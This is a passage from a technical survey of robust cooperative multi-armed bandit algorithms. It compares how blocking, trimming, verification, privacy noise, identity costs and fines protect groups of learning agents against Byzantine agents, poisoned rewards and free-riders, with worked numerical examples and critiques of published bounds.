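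If the neighbour is honest, it has almost certainly received a recommendation for the agent's favourite arm by then. It either adopted that arm or already had a better one, in which case it may even have blocked the agent for recommending a worse arm. Either way, its next recommendation should be about as good as the agent's favourite or better, so the agent has no reason to block it. Once estimates are reliable, honest neighbours therefore stop blocking each other, and the best arm can spread along the line.

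The attack in the example no longer works, because an agent that has just adopted a new arm that the Byzantine agent recommended doesn't block anybody for a while. In the late stage, all honest agents have had the same favourite arm for a long time, and they block bad advisers as before.

On any connected network with two-way links that meets the conditions below, the regret of honest agent i is of order

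(B_i + K/H) log T/Δ,

where B_i is the number of its Byzantine neighbours. For 1,000 arms, 50 honest agents and ten Byzantine ones, the factor is 22 for an agent with two Byzantine neighbours and 20 for an agent with none. In the long run, an agent with no Byzantine neighbours does as well as it would if there were none anywhere in the network. They can delay the spread of the best arm to it, but this adds only an amount that doesn't depend on T. For short runs, that amount may still matter more than the rest.

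Unlike DeMABAR, this method does not require an honest majority in every neighbourhood. An agent with one honest neighbour and nine Byzantine ones still has a factor of only 29.

### What the guarantee assumes

The honest agents must form a connected network among themselves. If a Byzantine agent is the only link between two honest groups, it can hide the best arm from one of them indefinitely. Links must also be two-way, because the argument for the new rule relies on an agent's neighbours hearing its advice. This excludes networks where people follow others who don't follow them back.

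At least one honest agent must have the best arm in its fixed set, and choosing the sets at random ensures this only with high probability. An organisation that cannot estimate H can give every agent a larger set, but the agents then have to explore more.

There must also be a single best arm, the same for every agent. If two arms are equally good, honest agents may settle on different ones and mistake each other's good advice for bad. Each arm's mean reward must stay constant throughout the run, and agents must see their true rewards. If an attacker can alter what an agent observes, the agent can no longer test advice reliably and may block honest agents.

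### Later work

Little later work seems to have developed blocking itself. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chawla, Vial and colleagues (2023) study honest agents with different best arms. Their example is people using reviews to find a pizzeria, some wanting Neapolitan pizza and others Chicago deep dish. A reviewer who says only that a place is excellent may have different tastes from the reader.

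An agent could treat everyone with a different taste as Byzantine and block them. Suppose 100 people with five different tastes, 20 people per taste, choose among 1,000 pizzerias. The blocking bound has a factor of 1,000/20 + 80 = 130. Chawla and colleagues show that a slightly modified GosInE without blocking has a factor of 1,000/20 + 5 = 55. The 80 other people are honest, so they eventually recommend only four different pizzerias, which take few trials to test. If each person knows four others with the same taste, the factor falls to 51.

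This comparison is between upper bounds and probably makes blocking look worse than it is. An agent that uses blocking would also hear of only a few different pizzerias from these people, and wouldn't have to test any of them from scratch twice. Giving up blocking leaves the group vulnerable to a single Byzantine agent.

Sharing only recommendations may also limit the spread of altered rewards. In *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, Shi (2026) notes that when agents exchange only the names of arms, an altered reward enters just one agent's estimates. Shi bounds the resulting damage to the whole group by the corruption budget C, up to logarithmic factors. When agents broadcast every reward, Shi puts the damage at up to M times as much. This second figure is doubtful, because agents that receive every reward can add them up themselves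 and get the same totals as under another protocol, for which Shi's bound is only C.

Shi also states that the recommendation protocol's total regret, apart from the damage from corruption, is of order √(MKT), as if the agents had pooled their data. This can't be right for the protocol as described, because each agent chooses arms from its own estimates alone. The agents are then M separate learners, and their total regret in the worst case is √M times as large as Shi's bound.

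A more useful idea in the same work is to attach a certificate to each recommendation. Agents can verify a limited number of rewards, and the certificate is a confidence interval for the recommended arm based only on verified rewards. Other agents ignore recommendations whose intervals are too wide or too low. In Shi's model, all agents are honest and only the rewards are corrupted. A Byzantine agent could invent a certificate, so a group with such agents would still need blocking or unforgeable certificates.

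## Protecting the group when honest agents see poisoned rewards

An honest agent can still mislead the others if an attacker has altered the rewards it sees. For example, a machine that shows advertisements may truthfully report clicks that a bot produced. Such an agent cannot protect itself by ignoring the group, because its own data are false.

### One agent's rewards can mislead everyone

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, studied attacks on CO-UCB, a method for groups of honest agents that share every reward immediately and run UCB on the pooled data. When all agents have the same K arms, an attacker who alters one agent's rewards can make the whole group pull any arm the attacker chooses, even the worst one, in all but order log T rounds. The total alteration is of order K log T, regardless of the number of agents. It stays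 small because UCB rarely tests arms that look bad. If a leader explores for the group, attacking that leader is enough.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of an altered reward, so one agent's false rewards can outweigh the true rewards of all the others. Suppose instead that each showing of an advertisement can record at most one click, and that 20 agents show the two advertisements equally often and share their clicks. The worst an attacker can do to one agent is erase all its clicks on A and add a click to every showing of B. The pooled rate for A then falls from 60% to 57%, and the rate for B rises from 50% to 52.5%, so A stays ahead. With M agents, rejecting impossible rewards blocks an attack through a single agent unless the gap between the two true rates is below about 1/M.

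When agents have different sets of arms, an attacker may have to alter rewards much more to steer them to a chosen arm. Suppose agent 1 can pull arms 1, 2 and 3, agent 2 can pull only arms 1 and 2, and the attacker wants agent 1 to pull arm 3, the worst. Agent 2 keeps producing true rewards for the two better arms, so the attacker has to keep altering them. Zuo and colleagues prove that the total alteration then grows in proportion to T.

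An attacker sometimes cannot make every agent choose badly with only small total changes to the rewards. If agent 1 has arms 1 and 2, agent 2 has arms 2 and 3, and lower-numbered arms are better, an attack that pushes agent 1 to arm 2 also gives agent 2 steady evidence about its own best arm. However, Zuo and colleagues show that an attacker can often cause regret proportional to T for a large part of the group by altering the rewards of a few agents, with the total change growing only logarithmically with T.

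### Letting new data outgrow an early attack

The main defence is to keep sampling every arm. Gupta and colleagues introduced it for a single learner in BARBAR, and later methods for groups, including DeMABAR, build on it. In BARBAR, as in DeMABAR, each epoch is about four times as long as the one before, and the learner re-estimates all gaps from that epoch's rewards alone.

In each epoch, the learner pulls every arm often enough to measure its mean reward to within about an eighth of its previously estimated gap. If an attack makes the best arm look 0.8 worse than it is, the next epoch reduces the error to about 0.1, and the one after to about 0.0125.

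Suppose the attacked epoch has N rounds. Shifting an arm's average by 0.8 throughout uses 0.8N of the corruption budget. The learner may then lose about 0.8 per round for the next 4N rounds, 0.1 for the 16N after that, 0.0125 for the 64N after that, and so on. These losses of 3.2N, 1.6N, 0.8N and so on add up to 6.4N, which is eight times the corruption the attacker used. The total loss stays proportional to the budget however long the run lasts, because the loss per round shrinks faster than the epochs grow.

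BARBAR's regret bound contains a term of order KC, while the known lower bound is of order C. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, trace the factor K to BARBAR's epoch lengths, which depend on the number of planned pulls. An attacker can lengthen the next epoch by distorting the estimated gaps that determine those pulls. Hu and Chen fix the lengths in advance and give any spare rounds to the arm that looked best. If that arm is not actually the best, the added regret does not grow with T.

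The argument also depends on when the attacker acts. The corruption budget counts changes even to arms that the agent does not pull. Agents choose arms at random in the planned proportions, so an attacker who must act before the choice has to use some of its budget in every round. An attacker who sees the choice first can change rewards only in rounds when the agent pulls the targeted arm. If that happens in 1% of rounds, the shift of 0.8 uses 0.008N of the budget, and the damage is 800 times the amount used instead of eight times.

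The papers on group algorithms below, including Hu and Chen's, mostly assume that the attacker acts first. A click-fraud bot does not fit this assumption, because it sees which advertisement appeared before it clicks.

### What a corruption budget costs each agent

Group regret bounds are easy to misread because some papers state regret for the whole group and others state it per agent. All of them sum C over every agent and round.

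Liu, Li and Li (2021) gave the first algorithm in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*. A leader divides the K arms among the M agents, so each explores about K/M arms plus the one that currently looks best. Arms that look bad are pulled less often, but are pulled more again if their results improve. Without an attack, this almost never happens, so the safeguard adds little regret. The group's total regret is of order MC + K/Δ, up to logarithmic factors. Hu and Chen, and later Hu and colleagues, list this as each agent's regret in their comparison tables, which overstates it by a factor of M, since the corruption term averages C per agent.

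The factor M comes from dividing the arms among the agents. Suppose only one of 20 agents explores advertisement A during an epoch of 10,000 rounds. With a budget of 2,000, an attacker can lower that agent's rewards for A by 0.2 in every round, and all 20 agents then underrate A by 0.2. If all 20 explored A equally, the same budget would shift the pooled average by only 0.01. Sharing the pulls of each arm among the agents is therefore safer than dividing the arms.

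In Hu and Chen's algorithm, every agent pulls the arms in the same proportions and broadcasts its totals at the end of each epoch, which takes about M log(MT) broadcasts in all. Each agent's regret from corruption is then of order C/M. Liu and colleagues prove that the group's expected total regret is at least of order C, so no algorithm can do better in general.

*Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) allows agents to have different sets of arms. If at least M_min of the M agents can use each arm, the group's total regret from corruption is of order (M/M_min)·C, where C is the corruption level. When all agents have the same arms, this is C for the group, or C/M per agent on average. If only five of 100 agents can use one of the arms, the bound rises to 20C for the group, or C/5 per agent on average.

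This result depends on how agents weight the shared rewards. An arm that is a poor choice for one agent may be the best available to another, which then pulls it far more often. Simple pooling would give the second agent most of the influence over the estimate, and an attacker could concentrate on that agent. Ghaffari and colleagues instead divide each agent's total reward by its expected number of pulls and give the resulting averages equal weight. With simple pooling, their bound for the group is MC.

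In DeMABAR, the corruption term disappears if the attacker reaches at most a fraction α of each agent's neighbourhood, because the algorithm then trims poisoned averages as it would trim false reports. Hu and colleagues prove this for every agent, including those whose rewards the attacker alters. DeMABAR can trim an attacked agent's own average too, so its neighbours' data correct its estimates. If the attacker reaches more than a fraction α, each agent's corruption term is of order C/((1 − 2α)v), where v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood.

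Since all agents are honest in this setting, they can also relay one another's messages, which would be unsafe with Byzantine agents. On a ring, relaying over five steps enlarges each neighbourhood from 3 agents to 11.

For 20 agents with equal arms, a complete network and a budget of 500, the corruption terms without constants are:

| Algorithm | Regret in the theorem | Corruption term in the theorem | Per agent |
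|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whole group | MC = 10,000 | 500 on average |
| Ghaffari and colleagues | Whole group | C = 500 | 25 on average |
| Hu and Chen | Each agent | C/M = 25 | 25 |
| DeMABAR with α = 1/3, more than a third attacked | Each agent | 3C/M = 75 | 75 |
| DeMABAR with α = 1/3, at most a third attacked | Each agent | None | None |

The regret bound in the last row is too low for large groups, because its proof has the same error as the proof of DeMABAR's bound for Byzantine agents. An attacker who controls the rewards of a fixed minority of agents can make those agents' records look like the ones used to prove the α√T lower bound, so the group must still suffer some regret from the attack.

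These bounds are useful for comparing how damage grows, but their constants are too large for a designer to use them to predict the damage. In Hu and Chen's proof, the constant on C/M is about 2,900, so a C/M of 25 adds about 72,000 to the bound. An agent that always pulled the worse of two arms with a gap of 0.1 would lose 100,000 over a million rounds. With 20 agents and 20 arms, Ghaffari and colleagues' constants would make the first epoch last about 260 million rounds, compared with about 5,300 in Hu and Chen's algorithm.

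### Does sharing raw rewards multiply the damage?

Shi's doubtful claim that sharing raw rewards can multiply the damage by M rests on a way of counting. Shi counts an altered reward once for every separate estimate that includes it, and calls the total the effective corruption. For 20 agents and a budget of 500, the figures are:

| What agents share | Estimates that include each reward | Effective corruption |
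|---|---|---|
| Every raw reward | 20, one per agent | 10,000 |
| Totals and pull counts | 1, common to all | 500 |
| Names of recommended arms | 1, the agent's own | 500 |

Shi's regret bound for the group contains this effective corruption, up to a logarithmic factor. But the first two rows differ only in the counting, since the agents' averages are the same in both.

The extra damage comes from Shi's confidence radius, which includes an arm's effective corruption divided by its number of pulls. After 10,000 pooled pulls, a corruption budget of 500 can shift an average by at most 0.05 under either protocol. For raw rewards, however, Shi's radius uses an effective corruption of 10,000, so it allows for a shift of 10,000/10,000 = 1, the whole range of possible rewards. Agents that use this radius keep exploring for much longer than necessary. In Shi's simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents,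 regret under raw sharing grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, which an unnecessarily wide radius would explain.

Shi also gives a lower bound of order MC for raw sharing, but the proof lets the attacker exceed its corruption budget, C. The attacker has to hide the gap between two arms every time the better one is pulled, and the gap chosen in the proof can require up to MC/8 of corruption. With 20 agents and a budget of 500, that is 1,250. The M-fold penalty is therefore an upper bound for one way of setting the radius, and nobody has shown that it is unavoidable.

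Copying rewards between agents multiplies the damage if agents count altered rewards more often than true ones. This could happen if a message reached an agent by several routes and the agent counted it each time. Agents can avoid this by labelling each reward with its source and round, or by sharing totals, which also takes fewer messages.

Unlike the epoch-based algorithms, Shi's method also requires agents to know how much of the budget the attacker spends on each arm, so that they can compute the radius. If they know only the total budget and allow for all of it on every arm, the corruption term grows by a factor of K.

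### Paying for verified rewards

No sharing scheme helps if C grows in proportion to MT and the attacker can reach every agent. For example, if 20 agents each show advertisements to a million visitors, a budget of 2 million is enough to make A and B look identical throughout. Sublinear regret then requires some clean information from outside.

Shi models this information as verified feedback. After choosing an arm, but before seeing the reward, an agent can choose to verify the reward, which guarantees that it sees the true one. The group can verify at most ν rewards in total. For an advertiser, verification might mean checking that a click came from a real customer. The attacker may know which arm the agent chose and whether the agent will verify the reward, but can't alter a verified reward.

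The agents broadcast their verified rewards and compute a confidence interval for each arm from these alone. Once the lower end of one arm's interval is above the upper ends of all the others, every agent switches to that arm permanently. For ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, this happens once each arm has about

8 ln(2KMT/p)/Δ²

verified rewards, where p is the accepted chance of error and Δ is the smallest gap. (Shi's theorem also covers rewards with several parts, such as speed and reliability, that agents combine into one score.)

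With two advertisements, a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, the 20 agents need about 18,000 verified rewards per advertisement, or 36,500 in all, which is 0.18% of their 20 million showings. If they verify everything at the start, they finish in about 1,800 rounds and lose about 1,800 clicks, compared with 2 million if the attack leads them all to B. After that, their regret does not depend on C.

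Agents need to verify many more rewards when arms are close. With a gap of 0.01, they would have to verify about 3.65 million rewards, or 18% of the total. They also have to verify rewards from bad arms, since they cannot rule an arm out using rewards that may be false. If C is small compared with MT, or the attacker reaches only a few agents, a corruption-tolerant or trimming algorithm may be more efficient.

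### Telling poisoned rewards from dishonest agents

A group often can't tell from reports alone which threat it faces, because an honest agent with poisoned rewards can send exactly the same messages as a Byzantine one. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) proves a related limit for cooperative teams by constructing two cases with identical public records. In at least one of them, the security loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, even though the team's ordinary regret is zero.

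A designer can compare an agent's reports with a trustworthy log of what it observed. A Byzantine agent's reports may differ from its log, while the reports of an honest agent whose rewards were poisoned will match. Verifying some of the logged rewards can then show whether the observations were false. The designer can also consider which machines an attacker could affect. Stolen credentials let an attacker send false messages from particular machines, whereas fake customers can affect the rewards of every machine that serves the public.

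If the attacker can reach only a minority of agents, the distinction matters less, because the designer can treat every agent with false rewards or false messages as Byzantine and choose α to cover both. DeMABAR has guarantees for each threat, subject to the reservation about large neighbourhoods. Jadbabaie and colleagues' Byzantine-UCB also protects agents whose observations an attacker falsifies, though its regret is of order T^(3/4).

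If an attacker can corrupt most agents' rewards, the group needs a method designed for a corruption budget, and most such methods assume that agents' messages are honest. Hu and Chen average all reports, so one Byzantine agent can corrupt the result. Ghaffari and colleagues leave false messages to future work, and Liu and colleagues rely on a leader that a Byzantine agent could impersonate or replace. DeMABAR tolerates widespread poisoning with additional regret proportional to C, but Hu and colleagues prove this separately from their theorem for Byzantine agents. Neither theorem covers a group in which some agents lie while an attacker also alters most of the other agents' rewards.

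## Deciding who takes part: identity, privacy and incentives

Every bound for Byzantine agents assumes a limit on their number, which someone has to enforce. Suppose ten honest agents report click rates to a server that takes the median, and anyone can open an account for free. One dishonest person opens eleven accounts and reports 0 for advertisement A from all of them. Eleven of the 21 reports are now 0, so the median is 0. The fraction of Byzantine agents, α, is 0.52, even though only one of the eleven people is dishonest.

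In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under many false accounts. The number needed depends on the method. If ten honest agents work without a server and everyone is connected to everyone, five false accounts are enough to break Zhu and colleagues' condition of 3f + 1 neighbours. Groups that share only recommendations can tolerate more. With 1,000 arms, eleven false accounts raise the factor in the blocking bound from 100 to 111, and it takes 900 to raise it to 1,000, the value for an agent learning alone. But blocking is much less effective when accounts are free, because the attacker can replace a blocked account with a new one that has no record.

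Digital signatures don't stop one person from posing as many agents, because a signature only proves that a message came from the holder of a particular key, and one person can hold many keys. A company that owns all its machines can issue one key to each, but a public service has to check identities or make accounts expensive. If each account costs $100, an attacker needs $1,100 to outnumber ten honest agents and $100,100 to outnumber 1,000. Honest agents have to pay the fee too, so a small group may be unable to set it high enough to deter an attacker.

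### A bandit on a blockchain

*Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Xu and Klabjan, 2024) replaces the trusted server with a blockchain, a shared record that participants can add to but not rewrite. The blockchain is permissioned, with a fixed list of participants, so somebody must already have kept out false identities.

1. Every participant pulls an arm. Honest participants take the arms in turn at first, and later use UCB with the group's agreed estimates.
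2. A lottery that anyone can check selects validators, who process the reports, and commanders, who propose results. Participants send the validators their average rewards.
3. The validators exclude participants that have pulled an arm too rarely. They use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that can compare pull counts without revealing them. They then drop the f highest and f lowest averages.
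4. Each commander signs a list of the accepted reports, and the validators sign it and pass it on. A commander that signs two different lists thereby exposes itself. The validators adopt the majority version.
5. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, checks the new estimates. Participants receive their rewards only if it approves them.

Signatures let loyal generals agree however many traitors there are, so this design can avoid the two-thirds rule for agreement. But the report they agree on can still be false, since a participant can sign a false click rate. The smart contract only checks that an estimate is at most 2, so an estimate of 0 for the best arm would pass.

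Xu and Klabjan prove regret of order log T under several sets of conditions:

| Honest share | Main further conditions |
|---|---|
| At least two-thirds | None on how the others misbehave |
| At least half | Payments depend on the size of the error |
| About a quarter | Those who only falsify rewards are fewer than the honest; fewer than half of all participants attack the agreement |
| Any | Fewer than half falsify rewards, fewer than half attack the agreement, and nobody does both |

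The last row is consistent with the one-half limit. Among 100 participants, four could be honest, 48 could falsify rewards and 48 could attack the agreement while reporting true averages. True averages would still outnumber false ones 52 to 48.

In Xu and Klabjan's scheme, each honest participant loses c and each malicious one gains c if a malicious participant's report enters the estimate. The payments are meant to keep malicious participants active so that the others can identify them. But whoever makes the payments has to know who is malicious and, in the version where half the participants are honest, how far the estimates are from the true means. A designer with that information would not need the algorithm. Xu and Klabjan also note that when c is fixed, a malicious participant does best by reporting accurately enough to stay hidden.

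Their regret bound doesn't show that cooperation helps. The first theorem bounds each honest participant's regret from each worse arm by 4C₁ log T/Δ, where C₁ is at least six times the number of honest participants times the variance of a reward. With 20 honest participants and a variance of 0.25, 4C₁ is at least 120, compared with 8 for a participant running UCB alone. For the two advertisements and a million visitors, the bound is at least about 16,600 lost clicks per participant, compared with 1,100 for working alone. The factor of 20 for the number of honest participants comes from a loose inequality for the variance of an average, so a better proof might remove it.

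The regret bounds also do not account for communication. If all 20 participants are validators and take turns as commander, and each validator passes every list on once, reaching agreement takes 7,220 messages per round, or 7.2 billion in a million rounds. Choosing fewer validators would reduce this number. Xu and Klabjan propose ranking participants by how close their reports have been to the agreed estimates and selecting the top H to 2H − 1 as validators. Most validators are honest if every honest participant ranks above every malicious one. The proof assumes that false rewards differ from honest ones by a fixed margin, but those in the inconspicuous attack behind the α√T bound would not.

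### Finding dishonest users from their behaviour

A service that can't verify identities may still be able to detect dishonest users while it learns. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (2023) studies a recommender in which users have different tastes and some click or review dishonestly. The work is also a chapter of Wang's thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* (2025).

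The algorithm RCLUB-WCU groups users who seem to have the same taste and robustly estimates each group's preferences. A second algorithm, OCCUD, compares each user's behaviour with the estimate for their group and flags users who differ by more than chance would explain. Once RCLUB-WCU has learned the groups, a flagged user is corrupted with probability at least 1 − 5δ, where the designer chooses δ. For example, setting δ to 1% gives a probability of at least 95%.

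This guarantee limits false accusations but doesn't ensure that OCCUD will find every corrupted user, so a designer can't assume that the users it doesn't flag are honest. Users whose false clicks stay within the normal variation of honest clicks are hard for any method to detect. Many fake accounts that consistently pretend to share a taste could also look like another group of ordinary users.

In experiments, OCCUD did better than a baseline that knew the true percentage of corrupted users. Wang describes its accuracy as comparable to that of the best offline deep-learning detectors, but the original paper says a direct comparison isn't possible because those detectors need all the user data in advance.

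Removing the users it does find can be worthwhile, because lowering α helps a large group more than adding members does. But expulsion, unlike a temporary block, permanently excludes a wrongly accused user, and a real attacker can return under another name if accounts are free.

### What privacy costs

Honest agents may refuse to take part if their reports reveal too much, such as which advertisements a person clicked on. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a message. It requires that changing one item of data changes the probability of any message by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 10% for ε = 0.1.

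In Dubey and Pentland's private algorithm, each agent adds random noise to its average rewards before sending them, and updates the averages only at intervals so that it reveals less. Because the sender adds the noise, a curious recipient can't avoid it. Privacy adds M(1/ε + 2.6) times the sum of the gaps to their regret bound, where M is the number of agents, however long the run. For 100 agents, two advertisements with a gap of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 126 lost clicks across the whole group, compared with about 1,100 from the main learning term on a complete network.

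The bound is probably too low, because the algorithm uses the ordinary UCB confidence radius, which doesn't account for the noise. After n pulls, the noise has a standard deviation of √2·n^(v/2 − 1), where v is a parameter between 1 and 1.5. With v = 1.2 and 100 pulls, this is 0.22, while randomness in the rewards contributes at most 0.05.

Dubey and Pentland extended their approach to arms with features in *Differentially-Private Federated Linear Bandits* (2020), which they describe as the first work on privacy for federated contextual bandits. In *On Differentially Private Federated Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), Zhou and Chowdhury reported and corrected two errors in the state-of-the-art algorithm for this problem. The algorithm did not provide the privacy claimed for it, they found, and its regret bound was wrong because the noise had been miscalculated.

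Jadbabaie and colleagues have the server add the noise instead, because an attacker who controls a device could leave the noise out. The agents must then trust the server with their raw reports, and the noise protects them only from one another.

The Byzantine-UCB-DP algorithm has to protect running totals that the server updates after every episode. If the server added separate noise to each report, a total over 1,000 episodes would contain 1,000 pieces of noise. The tree-based method instead adds noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more episodes, and builds any total from at most ten of these noisy sums. The server also discards reports larger than an honest agent could produce. Privacy requires this step, and it also limits what a Byzantine agent can send.

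The noise raises the regret bound from order d·T^(3/4) to d^(3/2)·T^(3/4), a fivefold increase for 25 features. Dividing the privacy parameter (the equivalent of ε) by four doubles the bound. When reports are less frequent, the server needs more noise to hide each one, because it covers more rounds.

### Why private reports are harder to filter

Dubey and Pentland use one algorithm to stop agents from learning each other's data and another to guard against false reports, and they leave combining the two to future work. Agents in the private algorithm send noisy averages, while agents in the robust algorithm need individual rewards so that they can trim extreme values.

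Methods that trim averages avoid this conflict, but noise widens the spread of honest reports, which lets Byzantine agents shift the estimate further. In the example with 100 pulls, the spread increases from 0.05 to about 0.23. At α = 0.1, the worst-case shift of the median in a very large group rises from about 0.007 to about 0.03, and the confidence radius has to grow with it.

Hiding who sent each report also makes it harder to defend against dishonest agents. Zhou and Chowdhury get nearly optimal regret without a trusted server by using a shuffler, an intermediary that mixes up the messages so that the server can't tell who sent which. A server can still take a median of shuffled reports, but it can't track an agent's behaviour over time or expel one that lies. Somebody else would have to check that each agent sends only one report. If encryption reveals only the sum of all reports, the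 server can't even take a median.

### Agents that follow their own interests

Some agents cheat without wanting to harm anyone. If 20 agents divide the exploration of advertisement B equally, each shows it about 550 times and loses 55 clicks. An agent can avoid most of this loss by showing only the current favourite and waiting for the others' results, but if all 20 do this, nobody explores. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) cites a proof that such a free-rider's regret need not grow with T.

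*Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses fines to discourage free-riding among agents that face the same linear bandit. The agents report to a coordinator that does not observe their pulls or rewards.

1. Between reports, agents choose arms by a fixed rule that ignores their latest rewards. The coordinator can therefore work out which arms each agent should have pulled.
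2. Each agent reports its estimate of the weights.
3. The coordinator compares this with an estimate from the other agents' latest data, which the agent has not seen. It scales the difference so that, for an honest agent, each feature gives a value z from a standard normal distribution.
4. It fines the agent by an amount that grows almost as fast as e^(z²/2).

A free-rider's estimate uses less data, so its z varies more. The fine is designed to have an expected value of zero for an honest agent, but infinity for one whose z has a variance even slightly above 1 or a mean other than 0. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by cheating if the others are honest. Each agent's regret is of order d√(T/M), as in a fully cooperative group.

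The expected fine is infinite only if fines have no upper limit. With the settings from the experiments and a single feature, the fine is about 44 for z = 3, 1,300 for z = 4 and 93,000 for z = 5. If a contract caps the fine, or an agent can't pay it, the expected fine is finite and a little free-riding may be profitable. The proof also considers only two kinds of cheating, exploring too little and adding a constant to the reported estimate.

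In simulations with film ratings, a free-rider had lower regret than the honest agents but did worse once fines were included. In simulations with artificial data, the fines clearly identified free-riders that made 75% or less of their required pulls, but did not reliably identify those that made 90%. When rewards were much noisier than the coordinator assumed, honest agents also paid heavy fines.

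Barnea and colleagues' mechanism, CAOS, uses no money. Agents first reveal which arms they pulled. Only those that pulled their assigned arms then exchange rewards, and they forward everything they receive so that all of them have the same information. If agents exchanged rewards first, one could skip its exploration, collect the others' results and leave. An agent may leave whenever it expects to do better alone.

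This too makes cooperation a Nash equilibrium, with regret of order K log T/(MΔ) per agent when the group uses UCB. But the agents have to share the work fairly. Suppose an agent working alone has regret R, and a group of ten picks one member at random to bear 2R while the others bear about 0.2R each. The average is about 0.4R, but the chosen member leaves as soon as it learns of its role. The remaining nine pick another, who also leaves, and eventually everyone works alone.

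CAOS requires proof of which arm an agent pulled and what reward it received, such as a signature from the environment. Agents can withhold rewards but can't invent them. Barnea and colleagues leave false observations to future work.

Agents may also offer the arms, like restaurants that describe themselves to a delivery platform. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares each restaurant's rewards with a prediction based on its stated features and the other restaurants' data. If quietness is worth 0.4 and a restaurant claims a score of 1 instead of 0.5, its rewards over 100 visits fall about 20 units short of the prediction. The platform drops a restaurant when even an optimistic estimate of its rewards is below a pessimistic prediction. The test fails if a restaurant exaggerates a feature that no other restaurant has, because the platform then has no independent data on that feature's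 value.

### When an agent wants to do harm

These schemes work because agents care about their own regret, fines or sales. A competitor who gains $50,000 by ruining an advertising campaign will accept a fine of $1,000. In a Nash equilibrium no agent gains by cheating, but this does not limit the damage if one cheats anyway.

A dishonest agent can even use the fines to harm honest ones. In the scheme by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the coordinator pools reports without trimming them. If one of ten agents adds a constant to its estimate, its false data make up a ninth of the data the coordinator uses to judge each honest agent. Every honest agent's z then has a mean other than 0, so its expected fine is infinite as well. If all the agents add the same constant, the test can't detect it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that, with a single round of reports, such a shared bias can also be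 an equilibrium.

A saboteur can do less damage in CAOS because it can't forge rewards. But in the version that also deters cheating after an earlier deviation, everyone stops sharing once agents report that somebody has broken the rules, so one deliberate wrong pull can return the whole group to the solo baseline. Verma and colleagues guarantee that their platform is unlikely to drop an honest restaurant, but only if all the others are honest too.

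Incentives can reduce the number of agents that cheat for gain, but a group still needs a robust aggregation rule, with α set high enough to cover the saboteurs. Fines also depend on knowing who the agents are, since an attacker can abandon a free account instead of paying.

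## Testing a design in simulation

Regret is easy to measure in a simulation, because the designer sets every arm's mean reward and knows which agents are Byzantine. In a real system nobody knows either. The main algorithms for Byzantine agents all come with simulations:

| Tests by | Agents | Byzantine | Arms | Runs | Solo baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vial and colleagues | 35 or 40 | 10 or 15 | 75 or 100 | 50 | Yes |
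| *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* | 35 | 10 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Demirel and colleagues | 89 to 362 | 10% to 25% | 10 | 100 | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 or 10 | 1 or 2 | 4 | 50 | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | A small network | 2 | 10 or 20 | 50 | Yes |

Only Vial and colleagues publish a table of regret values. The other papers plot regret as curves, so a reader can see which algorithm did better but not exactly by how much.

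### Tests of sharing recommendations

Vial and colleagues gave the best arm a mean of 0.95, the second-best 0.85, and the rest random means below that. Their Byzantine agents recommended either random arms or, in a stronger attack, whichever bad arm the honest agent had pulled least. After 100,000 rounds, agents that blocked bad advisers had 40% to 46% of the regret of agents running GosInE, which trust all advice. The run was long enough for the attack to take effect, because in 316 phases a GosInE agent asks ten Byzantine agents for advice about 93 times, almost enough to hear of every bad arm.

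The table compares the blocking rule with just one other algorithm, GosInE. The curves also show agents working alone and an oracle group, whose honest members know from the start whom to block. Agents using the blocking rule performed more like the oracle group than like the solo agents, while GosInE agents performed more like the solo agents.

In a second test, the mean rewards came from MovieLens, a collection of real users' film ratings. Each film's mean was the share of its ratings from users of the same age, gender and occupation that were at least four stars out of five. With blocking, regret was 48% to 65% of GosInE's. The simulation still generated the rewards and the attacks.

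*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* extends the test to random networks in which each pair of agents is linked with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. On the sparsest networks and under the stronger attack, agents using the original blocking rule had more regret than agents working alone. Their results also varied much more from run to run, which suggests that honest agents blocked each other too much in some runs. The newer rule, which is slower to block, beat both GosInE and agents working alone on all three kinds of network. The original rule did slightly better than the newer one on the complete network, where news of the best arm spreads quickly.

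However, the tested version of the patient rule is much less patient than the one in the theorem. In phase 300 of the simulation, an agent could block an adviser if its favourite had stayed the same for about six phases and it had pulled the recommended arm at most 5,200 times. With the settings suggested for the theorem, the favourite must have stayed the same since phase 10, and the limit on pulls is j^(1/3)/40,000 in phase j. Since an agent pulls every new arm at least once, it could not block anybody under these settings before phase 64 trillion. The simulation therefore supports the idea behind the rule, but not the version with the proof.

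### Tests of combining averages

Demirel and colleagues compared Fed-MoM-UCB with Fed2-UCB, an earlier algorithm in which the server takes plain averages. The ten arms had means from 0.4 to 0.95, and choosing an arm within 0.189 of the best added no regret. In the first test, which lasted 50,000 rounds, 20% of clients were Byzantine and reported values near 0 for the three best arms and near 1 for the others. Fed2-UCB settled on a bad arm, while Fed-MoM-UCB eliminated all the bad arms.

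The second test lasted 100,000 rounds and used a milder attack, in which the Byzantine clients lied only about the three best arms. Fed2-UCB had lower regret than the robust algorithm when 20% of clients were Byzantine, but it failed completely when 25% were.

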